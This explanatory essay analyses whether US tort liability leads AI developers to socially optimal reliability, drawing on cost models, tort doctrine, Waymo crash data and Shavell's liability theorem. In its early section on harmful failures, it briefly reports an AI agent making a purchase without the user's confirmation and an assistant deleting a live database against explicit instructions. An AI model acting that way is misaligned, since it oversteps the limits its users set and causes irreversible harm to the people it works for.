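# Whether Tort Liability Leads AI Developers to the Socially Best Level of Reliability

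## What reliability targets and tort law are

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the share of uses in which it does its task without a harmful failure. A system with 99.9% reliability fails harmfully about once in 1,000 uses. A reliability target is the level of reliability that the company building the system decides to reach, and the company may set it before or after release. Tort liability is the duty under civil law to pay for harm done to others, and injured people enforce it with lawsuits. A developer that expects to pay for its system's failures has a reason to prevent some of them. Since the 1960s, economists and lawyers have argued about whether this incentive leads drivers and manufacturers to a sensible level of safety, and the same argument now applies to AI.

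### Harmful failures

The failures that matter here are errors that harm somebody's finances, property or health. If a chatbot misdates a battle and nobody relies on the date, the error is harmless.

An airline might run its customer service through an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The agent can change bookings and pay refunds, and it fails harmfully when it cancels the wrong passenger's flight or charges a card twice. A car that steers and brakes by itself while a person sits behind the wheel fails harmfully when it does not brake for a cyclist. Mistakes like the airline agent's already happen. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite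 instructions forbidding it.

A reliability figure such as 99.9% means little by itself. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept a claim of reliability only when it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. A car that brakes for nearly every cyclist on a dry road at noon may miss far more of them on a wet night. The evidence also goes out of date when the developer updates the model, because the tests were run on an earlier version. Pan and colleagues count unauthorized actions and privacy breaches as failures, along with wrong results, but they count it as a success when a system finds that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the matter to a human.

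The percentage also leaves out how bad the failures are, so a double charge and a collision each count as one. Rabanser and colleagues kept severity out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the rest. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks that included simulated airline requests, and ran each task five times. Their score measures whether an agent repeats its results, copes with rephrased instructions and broken tools, and can predict when it is likely to be wrong. It rose only a little over the two years, while accuracy rose a good deal. The score doesn't measure the share of uses without harm, however. The closest measure in the study is how often agents broke the airline's rules, and the newest models did so much less often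 than the old ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Why developers stop short of perfection

Some failures cost little to prevent, and a careful developer prevents them early. Preventing the rest costs more. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes small gains in performance that take drastically more data and time, until the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. Each improvement also prevents fewer failures than the last. Suppose the airline's agent handles 10,000 requests a day. Raising its reliability from 99% to 99.9% prevents 90 harmful failures a day. Raising it to 99.99% prevents nine more, and raising it to 99.999% prevents fewer than one more.

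Making an AI system more reliable takes money, and it can also make the system less useful or delay its release. The airline could have an employee check everything the agent does, which would catch most of its mistakes but remove most of the reason for having an agent. A carmaker could program its car to stop at every shadow, but few people would want to ride in it. Testing for another year can also improve reliability, but it makes everyone who would have gained from the system wait. That delay can lead to deaths if the car, despite its faults, already drives better than the people it would replace.

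How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on whether someone can catch its errors before they cause harm. According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

Societies accept some accidents in other fields too. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in 1965 of a collective "Decision for Accidents", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* illustrates the idea with a speed limit of 5 miles per hour. Such a limit would prevent a great many road deaths, but it would also spoil food on its way to market and slow down ambulances, and no country has adopted it. Even in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours rather than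 zero. Every developer therefore stops improving reliability at some point. Socially optimal reliability is the level at which the cost of preventing failures plus the harm from the remaining ones is lowest, counting everyone affected.

### Developers, deployers, users and third parties

Four kinds of people and firms have a stake in how reliable a developer makes an AI system. The developer builds the system. The deployer puts it into a service, as the airline does with its agent. The user is the person who operates it, such as the passenger who types a request or the person behind the wheel. A third party is someone the system affects who never chose it, such as the cyclist or a stranger whose card the airline's agent charges by mistake. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a carmaker writes its own driving software and also runs a taxi service with it. Writers use these terms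 slightly differently; Herbosch, for instance, counts the driver of a partly self-driving car as a deployer.

The developer decides how reliable the system is, but the harm from a failure usually also depends on what other people do. The airline can require a person to approve large refunds, and the driver can watch the road. The cyclist can fit lights, but she cannot opt out of sharing the street with the car and may not know that software is driving it.

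### How a US tort case works

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. The details vary by state, but the outline is much the same. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company she blames (the defendant) and must show that each part of her claim is more likely true than not.

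First, the defendant must have owed her a duty. This is usually easy to show, because the law puts everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, stress that this duty does not come from a contract. For example, a carmaker owes it to a cyclist who has never heard of the company.

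The cyclist next has to prove a breach or a defect. In an ordinary negligence suit, she has to show that the carmaker breached its duty by taking less than reasonable care. If she sues over a defective product, she has to show that something was wrong with the car when the company sold it.

Then she has to prove causation. She must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach or defect, and that the link between them is direct and foreseeable enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible.

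Finally, there must be damages, meaning a real injury that a court can value in money. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that risky conduct alone does not support a claim, however reprehensible. If the car narrowly misses a hundred cyclists, its maker owes them nothing. Bodily injury and property damage are the standard cases. Courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses and often leave those to contract law. A passenger who loses only money because of the airline's agent may therefore have no tort claim.

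What the plaintiff must show at the second step depends on the kind of liability. Under negligence, a developer is liable only if it took less care than a reasonably prudent developer would have taken. Not knowing about a common technique is no excuse, and following industry practice does not always protect a developer, since the whole industry may be lax.

Strict liability makes defendants liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Courts apply it, for example, to people who store explosives in populated areas or keep wild animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on tort theory (2003) illustrates the difference between strict liability and negligence with a mess on a neighbor's land. Under strict liability, the person who made the mess must clean it up, however hard she tried not to make it. Under negligence, her neighbor can demand only that she take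 ordinary care, and has to live with the messes that happen anyway.

Product liability law requires makers and sellers to pay for harm from defective products. Lawyers often call it strict because the plaintiff need not prove that the seller was careless, but Choi points out that most of it now depends on reasonableness. A design defect is a flaw in the design of a whole product line, and proving one usually depends on whether the maker passed over a reasonable safer design.

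It is partly unsettled which of these rules governs AI. A car is plainly a product, but *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. For an agent that exists only as software, the paper finds that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to the developer. In October 2024, the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved a project to develop legal principles for harm from AI.

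If the plaintiff wins, the court awards compensatory damages, which cover her loss, including medical bills and sometimes pain and suffering. If the defendant behaved especially badly, the court may add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Under comparative fault, the court divides responsibility for a harm among the parties by percentage. If a jury puts 20% of the blame on an injured cyclist who rode at night without lights, she typically recovers 80% of her loss. The parties settle the great majority of disputes before trial.

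### Deterrence and redress

The economic view of tort law treats an accident as a cost that somebody must bear. If the cyclist bears it, the carmaker can ignore it when deciding how much to spend on braking software. In principle the two could agree on a price for the risk, but a carmaker can't negotiate with everyone its cars might hit, so liability substitutes for that agreement. A company that must pay $100 for an injury will spend $90 to avoid it, but not $110. Making the party that can prevent harm pay for it may therefore lead that party to take the right amount of care. Calabresi and the judge and scholar Richard Posner both built on this idea, but Calabresi thought strict liability was the better rule and Posner preferred negligence.

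Many lawyers and philosophers think the economic account misses what a tort suit is. Under the theory of corrective justice, a leading version of which comes from the legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib, the carmaker owes the cyclist money because it wronged her. The economic account gives one reason for the carmaker to pay and another for the cyclist to receive money, which Posner says rewards her for suing, but neither reason connects the two of them. A fine of the same size, paid to the state, would deter the carmaker just as well but leave the cyclist's complaint unresolved. Economists reply that it is practical to leave lawsuits to people who have money at stake. That may explain why the arrangement is useful, but it doesn't answer Weinrib's question of why this defendant owes this plaintiff.

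The disagreement also extends to the idea of a best level of reliability. Finding that level means adding up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, so a company's $110 saving outweighs a $100 injury to a stranger. People who see tort as redress can answer that a company may owe strangers more care than it owes itself.

Most courts and writers accept that tort law has several purposes. The Congressional Research Service lists compensation, deterrence and punishment. Ramakrishnan holds that justice between the two parties is at the core of the law's structure, but he judges liability for AI mainly by its effects on society. One of his reasons is that when a technology carries a risk of enormous harm, preventing that harm may plausibly matter more than fairness between two litigants. Because deterrence is only one purpose of tort law, a liability rule that deters badly may still be worth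 keeping for the compensation it provides.

### The question

Under a given liability rule, a profit-maximizing developer will choose a reliability target by weighing what reliability costs, what customers will pay for it, and what failures are likely to cost in damages, settlements and legal fees. The question about deterrence is whether that target is also the best one for society.

Competition, as well as lawsuits, can raise the most profitable level of reliability. An airline will drop an agent that keeps losing its passengers' bookings, and Herbosch argues that if deployers knew the risks well, and only deployers suffered from failures, competition might be enough without added pressure from liability. But the cyclist buys nothing from the carmaker, so her injury reduces its profits mostly through lawsuits.

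If the developer sets its reliability target too low, people suffer injuries that would have cost less to prevent than the losses they cause. If it sets the target too high, it spends more on avoiding failures than the failures would have cost, or withholds a system that would have done more good than harm.

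## Working out the reliability level that is best for society

In the standard economic model of accidents, the socially best level of reliability is the one that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents. The economists John Prather Brown and Steven Shavell developed the model for ordinary accidents in papers of 1973 and 1980, and *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) adopts the same aim for AI. This benchmark counts costs to society as a whole, so it doesn't depend on who pays them.

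### The cost-minimizing failure rate

Let p be the failure rate, which is 0.001 at 99.9% reliability. Let C(p) be the yearly cost of reaching that rate, N the number of uses a year, and H the average harm from one failure in dollars. Expected harm is then N × p × H, and society wants the lowest value of

C(p) + N × p × H

Lowering p raises the cost of prevention and reduces the harm. More prevention is worthwhile as long as another dollar of it averts more than a dollar of harm. At the best p, the last dollar of prevention averts exactly one dollar of harm. In calculus notation, −C′(p) = N × H.

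C(p) includes lost usefulness as well as money spent. If a business slows its agent down with extra checks, the customers' lost time counts along with the engineers' salaries.

As a running example, suppose an AI agent does 10 million tasks a year for the customers of various businesses. A harmful failure costs $1,000 on average, and reaching failure rate p costs $10,000/p a year, so halving the failure rate doubles that yearly cost. The total cost of failures and reliability is lowest when 10,000/p² = 10,000,000 × 1,000, which gives p = 0.001, or 99.9% reliability.

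| Reliability | Failures a year | Prevention cost | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100,000 | $1 million | $100 million | $101 million |
| 99.8% | 20,000 | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 99.95% | 5,000 | $20 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | $100 million | $1 million | $101 million |

Raising reliability from 99.8% to 99.9% costs $5 million and prevents $10 million of harm, while raising it further to 99.95% costs another $10 million and prevents only $5 million more. The best level is therefore 99.9%. At that level the agent still fails 10,000 times a year, and some of those failures cost their victims far more than $1,000.

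The cost curve is an assumption, but research on machine learning gives it some support. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the chance of an accident as proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the amount of safety training data and β describes how easily the system learns. Spending rises in proportion to n. If β is 1, twice the data halves the failures, which is the curve in the example. If β is 1/2, halving the failures takes four times the data. If this steeper curve also costs $10 million at 99.9%, the best target drops to about 99.87%, with $6.3 million of prevention and $12.6 million of harm. The two costs are equal in the table only because of the curve used there, but the last-dollar rule holds for any smooth curve. Tsoy applies the model to lower-impact errors, excludes catastrophic risks, and assumes that more safety training never makes a system less useful.

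Mistakes about H have a limited effect on society's costs, because the best failure rate in the example varies inversely with the square root of H. If a failure costs $4,000, the best target is 99.95% and the lowest total is $40 million. If the developer wrongly kept to 99.9%, the total would be $50 million. A fourfold error in the harm estimate here raises society's costs by a quarter.

### How much people use the system

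The same square-root rule applies to N. If the agent's work grows to 40 million tasks a year, the best target rises to 99.95%, but the total cost only doubles, to $40 million, because the same prevention work protects every task. A system with many users should therefore be more reliable than a niche system that does similar work.

People also choose how much to use the agent. At 99.9% reliability, each task carries $1 of expected harm. If a task is worth only 40 cents to the customer after the cost of running the agent, society is better off without it. The full benchmark therefore includes both a failure rate and a level of use at which the last task is worth at least the harm it risks.

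Driverless taxis raise this issue in practice. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human drivers would have had in the same places. At that rate, about five and a half Waymo miles carry the injury-crash risk of one human-driven mile. Injuries therefore fall if the service drives fewer than about five and a half miles for each human-driven mile it replaces, but a trip that nobody would otherwise have made by car only adds risk. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but that figure does not follow from its crash rates.

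### Comparing the system with the people it replaces

Suppose that human staff fail on 0.3% of the agent's tasks and that the agent now fails on 0.2%. Over 10 million tasks a year, the staff's failures would cost $30 million and the agent's $20 million. The agent is more reliable than the staff but still less reliable than is best for society. At 99.8% reliability, the combined cost of prevention and harm is $5 million above the minimum.

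As Herbosch points out, the savings may also justify using a system that performs worse than people. If the agent failed on 0.4% of tasks, harm would be $10 million a year higher than with human staff. By this measure, society would still gain if the agent saved more than $10 million a year, or $1 a task, net of its own costs. This would be true even if the businesses kept the savings and their customers bore the extra failures.

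The result of any such comparison depends on which human drivers are included. The average for all drivers includes drunk and distracted people as well as sober and attentive ones. Waymo has tested its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The age of the cars also matters, since newer cars are safer. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% below those of drivers in general and 90% below those of people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

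Some critics object to using human drivers as the standard at all. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers that standard far too low. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, treats a reduction in net statistical harm as only a starting point, and doubts that it settles whether the public should accept the cars. The cost-minimizing benchmark partly supports this objection, because it implies that a carmaker should prevent any type of crash it can prevent cheaply, however badly humans drive.

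### When to release it

Until the agent is released, the failure rate stays at human staff's 0.3% instead of falling to 0.2%. Each month of delay adds about $0.83 million in harm, a twelfth of the yearly $10 million.

Delay can still be right if release would slow improvement. Suppose the developer needs twelve more months of work to get from 99.8% to 99.9%. If it releases now and does the same work while serving customers, society saves $10 million over the year and loses nothing afterwards. If serving customers slows the work, each extra month at 99.8% costs society $0.83 million, so early release is still better unless it delays the improvement by more than a year. If real use exposes faults that testing misses, release speeds up the work, which strengthens the case for releasing early.

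Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, modeled this choice for self-driving cars in 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, take 40 years to account for 80% of all miles driven, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

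Kalra and Groves compared the permissive 10% standard with standards of 75% and 90%. The 10% standard saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years, according to the passages of the study that appear in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The result depends on the assumption that the cars become safer sooner if they drive more miles on more kinds of road, so that a ban on sales also slows their progress.

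Kalra thought the right standard probably lay between slightly better than a human driver and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. The researchers did not conclude that regulators should allow every car that narrowly beats a human. Kalra also noted that nobody had an accepted way to tell whether a given car had met a standard. RAND disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

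We can now compare the scenarios with what happened. In 2020 nobody could buy a car that drove itself everywhere, and driverless cars reached the public as taxis, beginning with Waymo's service in Phoenix. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, found that from 2021 to 2024 those taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The taxis covered about 50 million driverless miles, against 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo therefore went far beyond a 10% improvement with a tiny share of the traffic, helped by simulation and by test driving with people aboard. This weakens the assumption that cars must be in mass use to become much safer.

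Delay still leads to more injuries, however, if the cars are already this safe. When Waymo's fleet was driving 4 million miles a week, the company estimated that the fleet was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. By that estimate, keeping the fleet off the road for a year would have led to about 45 more such crashes. Waymo also cites the RAND study to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology.

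### Where the numbers come from

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and companies often publish only one of these numbers. US regulators require companies to report crashes of their driverless cars but not the miles those cars drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage and its competitors do not, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

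The counts need cleaning. The IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports, incidents off public roads and events that were not really crashes. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. They needed this step because companies had to log even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. The researchers told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that reading reports by hand cannot keep up with growing fleets.

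Even careful comparisons of Waymo with human drivers have limits. The Inquirer notes that Waymo did not use freeways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there, and that a taxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Waymo answers the second point with its figures on airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Its rate of crashes that set off an airbag is also 82% below the human rate. Results for single cities vary more. IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's later figures, which count only injury crashes, show 90% fewer in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin.

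Rare failures are harder to measure than common ones. By a statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p uses without a failure. For the agent's target of 0.1%, that is 3,000 tasks, a few hours' work if someone can tell which tasks failed. Road deaths are much rarer. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, or roughly one death per 86 million miles. A carmaker would need about 260 million miles without a death to show that its cars had a lower death rate.

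Before the 2017 study, RAND researchers had concluded that test driving could not supply such proof before release because it would take decades or longer. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, most of them after it opened to the public, and it still considers that too few to draw conclusions about deaths. It therefore combines deaths with serious injuries, and reports 95% fewer crashes in that category. It has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These simulations cover only crashes that humans have already had, so they can't reveal a kind of crash that only software would cause.

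The most disputed step is putting a dollar value on injuries. Economists commonly value preventing a death by what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Counting medical bills gives much lower figures. A British study of car use, *A Stated Preference Study to Explore Market-Based Instruments to Reduce Car Usage*, values avoiding an emergency hospital trip at £17,148 for a serious casualty and £1,270 for a lesser one, in 2022 prices, and treats lost output as a separate item. Adding up bills and lost output leaves out pain and assigns a low value to injuries to retired people.

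### Harm that the formula misses

The formula treats harm as a yearly cost that a developer can reduce once it learns that p is too high, but some harm is irreversible. The airline's agent from the previous section can refund a double charge, whereas a carmaker cannot reverse a death and a company cannot recall private records that its agent has published. When a mistake is permanent and p is uncertain, waiting has a value that the $0.83 million a month does not include, because the developer may learn something in time to avoid the mistake. An average H is also a poor measure of a system's harm if most of the danger comes from one extreme loss.

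Other harm never enters the data. If a driver hits a parked car and doesn't report it, the owner still finds the dent. But a customer whose refund is $30 short may never notice, and no agency collects such errors the way the police collect crash reports. A developer that estimates p from complaints will therefore overestimate its system's reliability and stop improving it too early.

Average failure rates can also obscure who is harmed. Suppose the running example's agent fails on 0.05% of 9 million tasks for customers who write in English, and on 0.55% of 1 million tasks for customers who write in other languages. Its overall failure rate is the optimal 0.1%, yet the customers who write in other languages suffer more than half of the failures while submitting only a tenth of the tasks. The safety of automated cars also varies by situation. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual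 and automatic vehicles* cites research by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which automated cars crashed more often than human-driven ones at dawn, at dusk and during turns. Waymo's breakdown by type of crash shows that its 82% average reduction includes a 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians but only a 48% reduction in rear-end collisions with injuries.

A developer can deal with part of this problem by applying the last-dollar rule separately to each group of users or each driving condition. If $1 spent on non-English requests prevents $5 of harm while $1 spent on English ones prevents 50 cents, moving money to the non-English requests reduces total harm at no extra cost. The rule doesn't help when protecting a small group is expensive. It also ignores the timing of harm. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, ask how policymakers should weigh small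 risks now against larger gains later. People injured by early cars may not live to benefit from later ones.

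## Predicting what a developer chooses under each liability rule

We can predict the developer's choice with the same kind of calculation we use for society's, but with the developer's own costs: prevention, the damages it expects to pay, and the income it loses if buyers worry about failures. We first assume that every victim with a valid claim sues, courts award exactly the loss, and lawsuits cost nothing. In practice, victims often recover less than their full loss, or nothing.

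### No liability

If nobody could sue, the developer in the running example would improve its agent only as far as buyers would pay for the improvement, which can be quite far. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010) gives the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that prevents $100 of accident losses. Buyers who understand the guard will pay the extra $25, so the manufacturer will add it even without the threat of a lawsuit.

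The agent's buyers are businesses, however, and its failures mostly hurt the businesses' customers. Suppose a business counts a share s of the harm when it decides what to pay for the agent. Each dollar of harm then costs the developer s dollars of income, and it minimizes

10,000/p + s × 10,000,000 × p × 1,000

The developer chooses a failure rate of p = 0.001/√s, where s is the share of the harm that buyers count. If buyers count all of it, s is 1 and the developer chooses 99.9% reliability, the best level for society. If each failure costs the business $250 in refunds and lost sales, and it ignores the other $750 of harm, the developer chooses 99.8% and society's total cost rises from $20 million to $25 million. If buyers count only 1% of the harm, the developer chooses 99% and the total reaches $101 million. Harm to a stranger whose card the agent charges by mistake doesn't affect the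 developer's choice unless the business expects her to make trouble for it.

Buyers also have to be able to tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates the problem with restaurants. If diners know the average risk of food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene has to charge more without attracting more diners, so no restaurant does it. Diners at least eat out less because they know the average risk, but every meal is more dangerous than it should be. Published tests of AI agents, such as those by Rabanser and colleagues, only partly solve this problem.

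### Negligence

Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays no damages for the failures that remain. Courts judge precautions rather than failure rates, but in the example each failure rate takes a set amount of spending to achieve, so a standard of care amounts to a required reliability. Suppose the standard is 99.9%, which costs $10 million a year to meet. A developer that falls short would spend at least $20 million a year on prevention and damages together, so it complies. By the same reasoning, it complies with any standard that costs less than $20 million a year to meet, meaning any standard below 99.95%.

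| Court's standard | Cost of meeting it | Developer's choice | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | $2 million | 99.5% | $52 million |
| 99.8% | $5 million | 99.8% | $25 million |
| 99.9% | $10 million | 99.9% | $20 million |
| 99.94% | $16.7 million | 99.94% | $22.7 million |
| 99.99% | $100 million | 99.9%, and pays damages | $20 million |

If a court sets the standard slightly too high, the developer makes its system too reliable. Meeting a standard of 99.94% costs the developer $6.7 million more than staying at 99.9% and prevents only $4 million of harm. But a standard of 99.99% is so expensive to meet that the developer stays at 99.9% and pays for the harm. Shavell notes that injurers who face a standard that high are in effect strictly liable.

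This $20 million threshold holds only if a careless developer pays for all its failures. Because the plaintiff has to prove causation, a court might make the developer pay only for the failures that meeting the standard would have prevented. Suppose the standard is 99.95%, which allows 5,000 failures a year, and the developer stays at 99.9%, with 10,000. It spends $10 million on prevention and $5 million on damages, which is less than the $20 million it would spend to comply. Under this rule, an excessive standard never pushes the developer past 99.9%. But the court would have to work out which 5,000 of the 10,000 victims would have avoided harm if the agent had met the standard, and with an AI system that may be impossible.

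A standard that is too low does harm under either version. A judge who knows little about AI may treat industry practice as reasonable care. In the example, developers would settle on 99.5% reliability if buyers noticed only 4% of the harm. If a court then adopted 99.5% as the standard because it was industry practice, the standard would reflect the buyers' ignorance, and the cost would be $52 million a year instead of $20 million.

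Even under the right standard, businesses use the agent too much. Each task still carries $1 of expected harm at 99.9% reliability, but the developer doesn't pay for that harm, so the price doesn't include it. Suppose businesses pay a flat subscription that covers prevention, plus the running cost of each task. They will submit any task worth more to them than its running cost. If 2 million extra tasks a year are worth 50 cents each after that cost, they produce $1 million of value and $2 million of expected harm to other people.

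Negligence can also weaken the incentive to do research. Suppose a new training method would halve the cost of reaching any given failure rate. The best target would rise to about 99.93%, and society's total cost would fall from $20 million to $14.1 million a year, a saving of $5.9 million. If courts raised their standard to match, the developer would spend $7.1 million on prevention, saving only $2.9 million. It would therefore turn down research costing $4 million a year that would be worthwhile for society. Shavell argues more generally that firms will neglect anything courts leave out of the standard, such as research into safety technology.

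### Strict liability

Under strict liability the developer pays for prevention and for all the harm, which is the total society wants to minimize, so it chooses 99.9% reliability. It also keeps the whole $5.9 million from the better training method. The court needs to know only how much harm the agent did, not what reliability costs. To cover the damages it pays, the developer adds $1 to the price of each task, and businesses stop submitting the 2 million tasks that are worth only 50 cents.

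That last step assumes that the work the agent no longer does causes no harm. The businesses might hand it back to human staff, who fail on 0.3% of tasks and so cause $3 of expected harm per task. Suppose the agent is 50 cents cheaper to run than staff, and that businesses don't pay for their staff's honest mistakes. The extra $1 in the agent's price makes it cost 50 cents more than staff, so the businesses use staff, and society loses $2.50 on every task. Something similar may have happened with small aircraft. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 2008 study by Randy Nelson and James Drews, which found that strict product liability raised the accident rate because fewer people bought new planes and more flew old, riskier ones.

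Courts are unlikely to apply full strict liability to most AI systems. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that they generally require an activity to be both uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care. An AI agent that millions of people use would be hard to call uncommon, even if it did great harm. Shavell considers it a logical error to require that an activity be uncommon, since a dangerous activity doesn't become safer because many people do it.

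### Shavell's theorem on care and activity

Shavell's 1980 paper proves these results in a general form. He separates how carefully a person does something (the level of care, x) from how much of it she does (the activity level, y). For a developer, y is the number of tasks it sells. The injurer gains a(x, y) from the activity after paying for care, and each unit of activity causes expected harm l(x), which falls as care rises. Society wants the highest value of

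a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Under strict liability this is also the injurer's own payoff, because she pays y × l(x) in damages, so she chooses the best level of both care and activity. Under negligence, an injurer who meets the standard pays no damages and maximizes a(x, y). She keeps increasing y until another unit is worth nothing to her, although it still endangers others. Shavell's example is a careful driver who goes out on a whim because she wouldn't have to pay for harm to pedestrians. With no liability, injurers don't take care either.

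The ranking changes when sellers hurt their own customers, because customers who know the risk treat it as part of the price. The table gives Shavell's results for sellers when only they can reduce the risk.

| Who gets hurt | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who know each seller's risk | Best outcome | Best outcome | Best outcome |
| Buyers who know only the average risk | Too little care | Best outcome | Best outcome |
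| Buyers who misjudge the average risk | Too little care, wrong amount bought | Right care, wrong amount bought | Best outcome |
| Strangers | Too little care, too much bought | Right care, too much bought | Best outcome |

The businesses' customers in the running example fall somewhere between buyers and strangers. They didn't choose the agent, but they can go elsewhere if it keeps making mistakes.

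Strict liability is no longer clearly the best rule when victims can also reduce the risk, as a cyclist can both by riding carefully and by riding less. Shavell proves that in such cases no liability rule based only on the losses and each side's care can produce the best outcome. The carmaker will sell the right number of cars only if it bears the whole loss from accidents, and the cyclist will ride the right distance only if she bears the whole loss too. Courts therefore have to decide whose activity matters more. Adding a tax on driving to the negligence rule could solve the problem, but courts can't impose taxes.

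The theorem makes the strong assumptions that everyone cares only about average gains and losses, the legal system costs nothing to run, courts judge care correctly, and it doesn't matter who ends up richer. It also assumes that money can make up for the harm. Shavell admits that strict liability won't correct the choices of diners who underestimate the risk of dying from a meal, since nobody can compensate them after they die.

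His assumption about competition also fits AI poorly. He assumes many sellers with a constant cost per unit, but the agent's prevention cost is the same however many tasks it does, and only a few companies sell the strongest models. Such a company can charge more than a task costs to run, so businesses may already use its agent less than is best. Adding another $1 for harm could then reduce use further. The theorem's prediction about reliability is more likely to hold than its prediction about use, because even a monopolist that pays for all the harm gains by preventing it when that costs less.

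### Why "strict" product liability resembles negligence

Cars and other physical goods fall under product liability, which is much less strict than the rule in Shavell's model. The California Supreme Court created the modern claim in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), and other states soon followed. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call the label "strict" misleading, because the victim still has to prove a defect.

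Liability is close to strict for manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its intended design, such as a cracked soda bottle. The maker pays even if it inspected every bottle. For design defects, courts use two main tests.

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk at a reasonable cost, and the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. This is close to the last-dollar rule from the previous section. If the agent is at 99.8%, a victim can point to a design at 99.9%, which would prevent more harm than it costs. If the agent is already at 99.9%, no safer design would prevent more harm than it costs, so the victim loses. A developer that expects courts to apply the test correctly will therefore stop at 99.9% and pay nothing for the remaining failures, as under negligence. The price again leaves out the $1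 of harm per task.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs win under either this test or the risk-utility test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), it limited them to risk-utility when the jury needs expert testimony to decide whether the product is defective. Most lawsuits over the inner workings of an AI system would probably need experts. A lawsuit over a refund agent that charges a card twice might not, since any juror knows it shouldn't do that.

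For AI, the outcome under the consumer-expectations test would depend on what people believe about the technology. If ordinary customers expect the agent never to charge them twice, every double charge shows a defect, and the developer is in effect strictly liable. If they have heard that AI makes mistakes all the time, they will expect errors and recover little for them. Neither belief has much to do with what reliability costs. A developer could even gain by spreading the idea that its agent is unreliable, since lower liability might outweigh the lost sales.

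In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against new laws for AI but thinks judges could impose true strict liability where AI systems physically injure users or bystanders, as they already do for manufacturing defects.

### An alternative design for a trained model

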